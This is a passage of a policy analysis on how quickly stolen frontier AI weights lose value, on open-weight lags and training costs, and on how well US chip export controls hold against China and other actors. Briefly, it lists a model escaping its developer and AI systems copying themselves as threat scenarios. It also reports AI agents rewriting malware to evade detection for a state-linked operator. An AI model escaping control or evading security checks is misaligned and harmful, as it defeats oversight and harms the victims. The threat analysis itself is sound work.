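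Government testers have found similar differences. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the model with earlier American ones. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It passed 42% of the checks, against 80% for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison. On a well-known public test, the two scored 75% and 90%. CAISI had put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

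For hacking, the most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program, and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In the longer attacks, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

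| Measured by | Open-weight models | Field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best at each score | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best at each score | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
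| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The same model can look close to the frontier on one task and far from it on another. When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the newest American models in a ranking of website programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

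Four months is therefore near the low end of the plausible range. Six to ten months seems a safer guess for how long a frontier model stolen on its release date would keep its relative value, and a model with an unusual strength could keep its advantage longer. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

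### What it costs to train a replacement

The value of a copied model also depends on what it would cost to train an equally good one today. As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same result. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the cost is:

replacement cost = initial cost ÷ (yearly efficiency factor)^years

Estimates of the factor vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, and Barnett cites 3 to 60. The table applies several values to a model that originally cost $100 million to train.

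| Yearly factor | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | $25 million | 6.6 |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 |
| 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 |
| 16 | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 1.7 |
| 60 | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.1 |

The formula covers only the cost of computation and assumes that chip prices stay the same. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubles about every two years. That would halve the two-year costs in the table, although the current shortage may have interrupted the trend. On the other hand, a newcomer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, which become cheaper more slowly, if at all. The highest factors can't hold for long, because at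 60 times a year the replacement would cost only about 8 dollars after four years.

Two older examples in the same paper fit the lower factors. Training an image classifier to the same accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 per year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 per year. Both declines include the effect of cheaper hardware.

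Over the few months of the open-weight lag, the choice of factor matters less than the table suggests. After four months, replacing the 100-million-dollar model would still cost 69 million dollars at a factor of 3 and 26 million at a factor of 60. If an open-weight developer then releases an equally good model, the replacement is free. For ordinary abilities, such releases end a stolen model's relative value long before falling training costs do. The yearly factor becomes important if companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai stop publishing their weights or remove a dangerous ability from a model before releasing it. The stolen copy would then keep its advantage until somebody could afford to train a substitute and chose to.

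### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates cover different periods and different parts of training. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute, and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

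That higher range probably includes some gains that didn't come from better training methods. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Many newer models are also reasoning models, which need less training to reach a given score but more computation each time they are used. A group that saves computation by training such a replacement will lose part of that saving when it runs the model.

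The result can also be almost any number, depending on which models are compared. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index and was trained with less than a seventh of the compute, according to estimates that Epoch AI labels speculative. If training methods had improved that much in one month, the yearly factor would exceed 10 billion. More likely, xAI used its chips less efficiently, or the estimates are wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a similar case in which a careless calculation would give a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The same study measured how much better models became each year at a fixed amount of compute, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest.

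How much better methods appear to contribute also depends on the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which studies image recognition, explains that early models can pass an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better methods appear to have contributed little. Early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to pass a hard threshold, so there better methods seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

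*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some innovations save a much larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones. Its evidence, which is partly extrapolated, suggests that two such innovations account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. One was the move to the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, from an older design that reads text one word at a time. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Over the same years, leading developers also increased their compute about fourfold a year, so part of what looks like progress over time may be the benefit of running known methods at a larger scale. If so, a group with a small budget gains less each year than the usual factors imply, and stolen weights stay expensive for it to replace.

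Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from higher-quality training data. It also warns that the existing estimates rely on little data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change a result almost tenfold. Gains from better data don't spread in the same way as published methods. A follower can get some of the benefit by training on the answers of a leading commercial model, but outsiders can't get answers from a secret one.

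The lower estimates are closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three of between about 3 and 4 times a year. For a group that must train a replacement on its own, a factor of 3 to 6 seems the most reasonable assumption. The higher range better describes large, skilled companies that can learn from the leaders' models.

### Prices per token and per task

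Most people never train a replacement. They buy access to an existing model, so the price of that access also affects how much a stolen copy is worth to them. UK AISI compared prices in its tests of hacking ability:

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Per task, against Opus 4.6 | Per task, against Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $85 | $15.17 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | $46 | $6.12 | – |
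| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | $85 | – | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | $1.19 | – | $0.28 |

Each task column covers only the tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. DeepSeek's model cost 71 times less than Opus 4.5 per token but 45 times less per task, which suggests it needed more tokens for the same work. GLM-5.2's cost advantage was smaller per token than per task, so it apparently needed fewer tokens. The price per token can therefore overstate or understate how much cheaper the work has become.

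The two open-weight models came out within two months of each other, yet one cost almost 40 times as much per token as the other. These are advertised prices, which a company may set low to win customers, so they don't show by themselves how fast the underlying cost is falling. One of the three estimates in the blog post is meant to correct for this by including only open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate is a fall by a factor of about 3 each year.

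A customer's total bill can rise while both prices fall, because people give better models longer tasks. The hacker who lets GPT-5.3 Codex use up to 10 million tokens on a problem pays more to get more ability. Still, someone who can get equally good answers for 28 cents has little reason to pay for stolen weights and the servers to run them, unless they need secrecy.

### Who benefits as training gets cheaper

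Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can reach it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. Both effects happen at once, and the second also helps organisations that were already ahead.

Suppose a large company spends 100 million dollars on each new model and a small one spends 1 million. If efficiency improves a hundredfold, the small company can match the large one's old model. But the large company's next model benefits from the same improvement, so it still uses 100 times as much effective compute as the small company's. If efficiency triples every year, the small company would remain a little over four years behind.

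This model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and that organisations can use only the AI models they train. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. Open-weight releases and leaks narrow it, but a leaked model gives its holder only a one-time gain in ability. The holder then falls behind again unless they can train a successor or obtain a newer model.

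Whether it matters that a leaked model falls behind newer ones depends on its use. In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading, only being better than an opponent counts, so a slightly older model may be worth very little. Other tasks, such as recognising a fixed set of voice commands, have a performance ceiling, and an old model that has reached it stays as useful as a new one. At some thresholds, a small improvement makes something possible for the first time. The largest developers usually cross such a threshold first, so a thief who takes their model right afterwards gets an ability that almost nobody else has.

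### Why someone would steal weights

Banerjee lists the reasons for stealing a frontier model's weights, including two that he considers weak. The last column of the table adds a judgement of how each reason is affected as the weights age.

| Motive | Banerjee's assessment | Effect of ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Sell public access to the model | Unprofitable, since the thief has fewer chips than the developer | Hardly matters, as there was little to gain |
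| Learn how the developer works | Reveals little beyond the architecture, with some exceptions | Value falls as others publish similar methods |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | A real motive, for example for surveillance or weapons development | Misuse remains possible |
| Sell the weights to another state | Might bring over $100 million, but he doubts it | Price collapses once a free model is as good |
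| Use a model before its release | Valuable if the model speeds up AI research | Advantage ends, but the research results remain |
| Publish the weights out of conviction | Possible for activists, unlikely for states | Copies stay in circulation |
| Escape by the model itself | Possible if the model has aims its developer didn't intend | Hardly matters if the aim is to avoid control |

Stolen weights may be hard to sell, because a state has little reason to pay 100 million dollars for a model if it can download a similar open-weight one a few months later. Publishing a stolen model or selling access to it would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then test any suspicious model with that phrase. A second theft from the same developer may also be harder, because the developer would improve its security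 after the first.

The main exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A thief who gained the same speedup for four months would complete 20 months of research. The improvements would go into the thief's next model, so the benefit wouldn't end when free models caught up with the stolen one. Twenty months is an upper bound, because a thief with few chips couldn't run the necessary experiments five times as fast. The developer would still have the same model and probably more chips, so the thief might keep pace with the developer without overtaking it.

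A stolen model also keeps its relative value for longer if it is taken before release. If a thief takes a model three months before release and free models match it six months after release, the advantage lasts nine months. The advantage lasts even longer if a developer keeps its best model for internal use, because competitors can't distil it.

### Does ageing make theft harmless?

Ageing considerably weakens the commercial reasons for stealing weights. A thief who wants to sell the file or access to the model has perhaps half a year to do so, and must first get the model running. If an unusual architecture makes that take three months, only about three months remain for selling.

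The argument works less well for misuse. When a free model catches up with a stolen one, the thief loses an advantage over other people but can still do everything the stolen model made possible. An Epoch AI report from October 2026 gives an example of what a model behind the frontier can do. It tested GLM-5.3, which trailed the closed frontier in hacking by six to seven months. The model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received, and worked out how to attack browsers without them. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing only one click by the victim, for roughly 1,000 dollars apiece.

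This example suggests that theft matters less if open-weight developers soon publish the same ability, because anyone can then download such a model without stealing anything. Safeguards are not a major obstacle to misuse, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's requests to develop exploits, and users can remove the refusals of any model they run themselves. The theft then brings misuse forward by roughly the length of the open-weight lag, and afterwards the thief can do no more than everybody else. The extra harm from the theft is small in this case only because the ability has spread to everyone, which may make the total danger larger than before.

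Leaked weights keep their value longer than estimated if developers of open-weight models don't release the same capabilities. For example, they might filter out knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, while a stolen model still has it. If training costs fall by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, the cost of training a substitute for a 100-million-dollar model would take between two and a half and four years to fall to 1 million dollars. The thief would keep the advantage for much of that time. Some specialised models are exceptions because they need little compute from the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3.

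Defenders can make an old model less useful even though the model doesn't get worse. Software companies can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that the stolen one would exploit, and UK AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for such preparation. This depends on users installing the fixes, and the Firefox attacks worked before users could install them. In biology, defenders may not be able to catch up. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

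## How well do the limits on hardware hold in practice?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese companies. This is the largest such effort by any government, so its results are the best evidence of whether anyone can withhold computing hardware from a determined buyer. Chinese developers have still obtained American computing power by buying permitted chips, smuggling restricted ones, and renting chips in other countries.

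### Four years of changing rules

The American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

The first export rules also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China for seven or eight months in 2023. The revised rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also covered the H800. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control agency, said it wanted to stop China from using such technology to modernise its military.

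| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| November 2023 | Limits cover chips like the H800, and buyers anywhere whose headquarters are in China |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and further limits on chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule introduces worldwide licensing; the government abandons it in May without ever enforcing it |
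| January 2026 | Officials may license some chips for China case by case |
| November 2026 | Limits cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would no longer presume that they should refuse a licence. This made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 in China. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but several times faster than anything the company had been allowed to sell there since 2023.

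The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of what American customers receive. If Americans had received 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy 200,000. Together, those would have about half the peak computing power of all the 950PR chips that Huawei planned to make in 2026. The buyer must also check who uses the chips remotely.

There seems to be no reliable public count of licensed H200 sales, but the sales are probably small, since Singh reports that Nvidia has lost access to China's domestic chip market. The newest Chinese models therefore depend on older stock, Chinese chips, or American chips obtained or used by means other than licensed sales.

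### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

A server with eight H200s fits on a pallet, so smugglers can move a lot of computing power in a few lorries. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single developer with 140,000 chips could build a frontier training cluster, but the chips presumably went to many buyers.

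Court cases give a rough check on this estimate. Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department doesn't say how many chips were involved. At 350,000 dollars per server, each billion dollars would buy about 23,000 H200s, so a few billion would be consistent with the think tank's range. Smuggled chips often cost more than legal ones, which would lower the number of chips, but the charges leave out shipments that investigators missed.

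A single smuggling case can be large. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that prosecutors accuse a Californian man of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. That would buy nearly 7,000 H200s at the same price, more chips than Mistral used to train Large 4.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and its customers include Chinese companies. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. The same month, American agents, together with Singaporean police, inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the case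 as a criminal investigation.

The American statement doesn't accuse Megaspeed of a specific crime, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that it announces no charges. No charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) by Public Trust Tracker, a website that follows such cases.

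Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Malaysia said it was investigating whether anyone had re-exported the chips. Both statements describe a possible smuggling route, but neither government has announced that chips reached China.

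The more serious claims come from the press. An investigation in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, which would be roughly 46,000 H200s. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

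*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays allegations by unnamed officials in a New York Times report. According to Public Trust Tracker's fuller summary, the officials said that Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025 and that the investigators declined a meeting. Commerce paused its work later that year, at the Justice Department's request according to the officials. The timing doesn't establish that the lawyer's contact caused the pause, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

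The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, American officials disagreed over evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy.

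Enforcement can be slow, even by the official timeline. At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the visit to Megaspeed, and the criminal case was still open more than a year later. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months, so whoever holds diverted chips can finish a large training run long before the investigation ends.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, this appeared to be legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

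Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A centre called A201 is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, citing the New York Times, says the centre is expected to supply a large Chinese technology company.

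The Institute for Progress projects that rented chips will provide a quarter of China's AI compute at the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If that is right, the ratio of rented compute to China's own would rise by 50% during 2027, from 1:3 to 1:2. The new American rule is meant to change the trend behind these projections.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the government collects comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know that the centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American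 arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

National Law Review calculated how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The H100 figure depends slightly on rounding; some calculations use a TPP of 15,824, which gives 759 chips. The threshold is about 95 servers, which would cost roughly 33 million dollars at 2025 prices and draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. A data centre with 758 chips could still repeat the computation behind Mistral Large 4 in ten to eleven months, or run between 9,500 and 38,000 agents at the rates estimated for an eight-chip server. The A201 centre would be far above the threshold.

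The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that already provided this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Officials decide on applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such services outright.

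Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including whether a Chinese company owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when someone else uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to supply it with models.

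Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to more American chips.

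### Ways around the new rule

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. National Law Review concludes that a Chinese company could rent computing power there without needing a licence under this rule. The American government could at least inspect those centres more easily than ones in Malaysia.

A customer could also divide its demand among several operators and stay below 758 chips at each. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole, which should catch most large training runs spread over several sites. Inference is harder to catch because it needs no links between sites.

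Another exception covers recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. Online shops and social media companies can rent as many chips as they like for this purpose if the supplier reports it. The same chips could train a language model overnight. The rule forbids this, but inspectors would need access to the data centre's records to detect it.

The legal basis is also uncertain. A bill to give the government authority over remote access, which the government had supported, passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the bureau can impose every part of the rule without such a law. The bureau also claims its 2023 rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.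 Companies may challenge the rule in court, and some customers may wait for the result before they give up their chips.

### After the meeting in Shenzhen

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Both leaders were friendly in public but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its account of the meeting, China promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who expected the new chip rule to test the détente.

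China can retaliate strongly through its control over critical minerals. Its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures a few days earlier, and the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and Xi and Trump expect to meet again in Miami in December.

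American officials may also disagree about how strictly to apply the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of restricting Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that Commerce might have waited to avoid damaging relations with China, according to ETV Bharat. The first licensing decisions will be better evidence of the rule's strength than its text.

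### Have the controls slowed China?

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the evidence is indirect. Chinese developers have themselves complained of a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been one. In December 2025, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models partly because it was trained with less compute.

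Chinese companies behave as if the chip shortage is real. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly fell back on smuggled Nvidia chips. Companies that could buy enough good chips at home would have little reason to break the law or send their work to Malaysia. This behavior is stronger evidence than what developers say, since a developer might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or win government support.

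The main evidence against the controls is that, after four years, they have not kept China from building strong models. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to ten months, and the leading open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese.

Chinese developers may still need the best chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Singh reports the claim but gives no independent confirmation. If it is true, these models are evidence that the controls failed to keep the chips from Chinese developers, though the companies could have rented them abroad rather than smuggled them. If it is false, better methods and distillation must have made up for more of the difference in hardware.

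A simple calculation gives an idea of what closing one of the leaks would achieve. If China lost all its rented compute and its remaining compute kept growing at a steady rate, the time to get back to the old total would be:

months to recover = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Rented share lost | Recovery if compute doubles each year | Recovery if it grows 2.6 times a year |
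|---|---|---|
| One quarter (end of 2026) | 5 months | 3.6 months |
| One third (end of 2027) | 7 months | 5.1 months |

The factor of 2.6 is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of the world's AI computing power, and China's may be growing more slowly. The calculation also treats all chips as equal. Rented Nvidia chips are probably better for training than most of the chips in China, so losing access to them could delay frontier training longer than the table indicates. Imperfect enforcement of the rule would shorten the delay.

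Critics argue that the controls help China in the long run. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia chips buys from Huawei instead. Its money helps fund Huawei's next chip, and its engineers find and fix faults in Huawei's software, which makes the chips more attractive to other buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly argued that selling more Nvidia chips in China would benefit the United States, though it would also benefit Nvidia. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 Huawei chips and its reported plan to train V5 on them fit the critics' argument.

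But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so it would have supported Huawei anyway. For now, Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers can't help it much until it can make more chips. The controls on lithography machines and memory make that harder.

The controls therefore seem to have slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years, and to have limited how many customers they can serve more than how good their best models are. The argument about substitution will become stronger if Huawei solves its production problems, because a company that has spent months moving its software to Huawei's chips would then have little reason to go back to Nvidia, even if the US government allowed it.

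## Which actors do the remaining limits stop?

Whether a shortage of chips stops an actor depends on how much computing its plans require, as well as how much it can buy. The United States designed its chip controls mainly against China, which already trains strong models. But a criminal who wants a model to look for flaws in one program needs only a single server, or perhaps just a stolen key to someone else's account.

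### One copy or many

Some harmful projects need a model's work only once. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the attacker can use it against every computer that hasn't been patched. Someone building a weapon can likewise keep using expert advice after getting it once. This kind of work can also be done slowly, since one server can do in a month what a hundred servers would do in about seven hours.

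Other projects need new computation for every victim, message or decision. A government that reads its citizens' messages has to process them about as fast as people write them, and a single server would fall further behind every day. An army that uses models to analyse battlefield reports needs the results while they are still accurate. Automated AI research produces ideas that anyone can reuse, but somebody has to test them in training runs, and a lead over competitors is worth little if the tests take years.

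Mass intrusion into computer networks takes more copies than looking for one flaw, but far fewer than a government needs to watch a whole population. Attackers can reuse a method of breaking in, but every victim's network is different and they still have to find the valuable data in it.

The last column of this table gives the input that each actor would run out of first if it tried to do more.

| Actor | Train a frontier model | Run one copy | Run many copies | What runs out first |
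|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power (China) | Nearly, some months behind | Yes | Yes, but fewer than it wants | Good chips |
| Smaller or sanctioned state | No, with few exceptions | Yes | Hundreds of servers, rarely thousands | Permission to buy chips |
| Company | Only the largest developers | Yes | Yes, by renting | Chips for developers, staff and organisation for others |
| Organised criminal group | No | Yes | Hundreds of agents or more | Access that nobody cuts off |
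| Small violent group or individual | No | Yes | For a while, with stolen access | Laboratory skill and materials for some weapons, time for hacking |
| AI system copying itself | No | Small models, in tests | Only on its developer's hardware so far | Servers it can break into or pay for |

### China

China's best models are only months behind the frontier, so chip limits matter more for how many copies it can run.

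For example, surveilling 1.4 billion people by reading their messages with Mistral Large 4 would take more than 5,000 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. It would take about 60,000 of Huawei's slower Ascend 950DT chips if the software ran equally well on them. That is more than a third of the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia. China could do this, but it would have to take the chips from training or paying customers.

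Computing power is harder to get for military use than for commercial use, because renting chips abroad could expose secrets. Chinese companies may get a quarter of their computing power from foreign data centres, but an army is unlikely to send secret plans to a data centre in Malaysia whose operator reports to American suppliers, so it would have to rely on chips inside China. Some military software doesn't need a data centre, however. A drone can run a small recognition program on its own processor, and limits on data-centre chips hardly affect that.

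China's lack of chips would probably matter most for automated AI research, because the agents' experiments compete for the same chips as the next large training run.

### Smaller and sanctioned states

Most countries have very little AI hardware. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted data centres of the large public cloud companies, and the data centres in 30 of those countries offered GPUs. He also cites an estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. The first count excludes machines owned by governments and universities, so a country without one of these data centres may still have enough chips to run a model.

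Many governments could afford the chips for a frontier training run. At 350,000 dollars per eight-chip server, the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range would cost about 440 million dollars. But governments would also need experienced developers and a seller who is allowed to deliver. An oil-rich state on good terms with Washington may get permission to buy the chips, while Iran or Russia has to use smugglers.

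Smugglers could still supply enough chips for some large projects. Reading the messages of 50 million people would take about 190 servers, or 1,520 chips, which would cost about 67 million dollars. Prosecutors allege that a single smuggler in California moved chips worth more than four times that much. So export controls may stop a sanctioned state from training a frontier model but still let it monitor its population.

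Such a state may not need its own chips for espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator whose methods and targets matched those of Russian intelligence, and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator used Anthropic's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. AI agents also checked whether security products recognised the operator's malicious programs, and rewrote any that were recognised until they passed.

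The operator's requests ran on computers that Anthropic supplied, so a ban on selling chips to Russia had no effect on them. Anthropic could stop the operation only by noticing it and closing the accounts.

### Companies

The handful of large developers that train frontier models could use more chips than they can buy. Most other companies can rent the computing power they need, so a lack of staff or the work of reorganising limits them first.

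Anthropic lists commercial spyware vendors, alongside state groups and criminals, among those who misuse AI. Such a vendor needs few chips to develop its product, since its customers can run the finished software. But it still needs suppliers willing to sell it computing power, and it has an address, a bank account and employees that a court can reach. A company is therefore easier to deter than a criminal group that runs the same programs.

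### Organised criminal groups

Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data and extort victims on a large scale, and that people with few technical skills were developing ransomware. The 2026 cases involve more automation. In one, people Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data on about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

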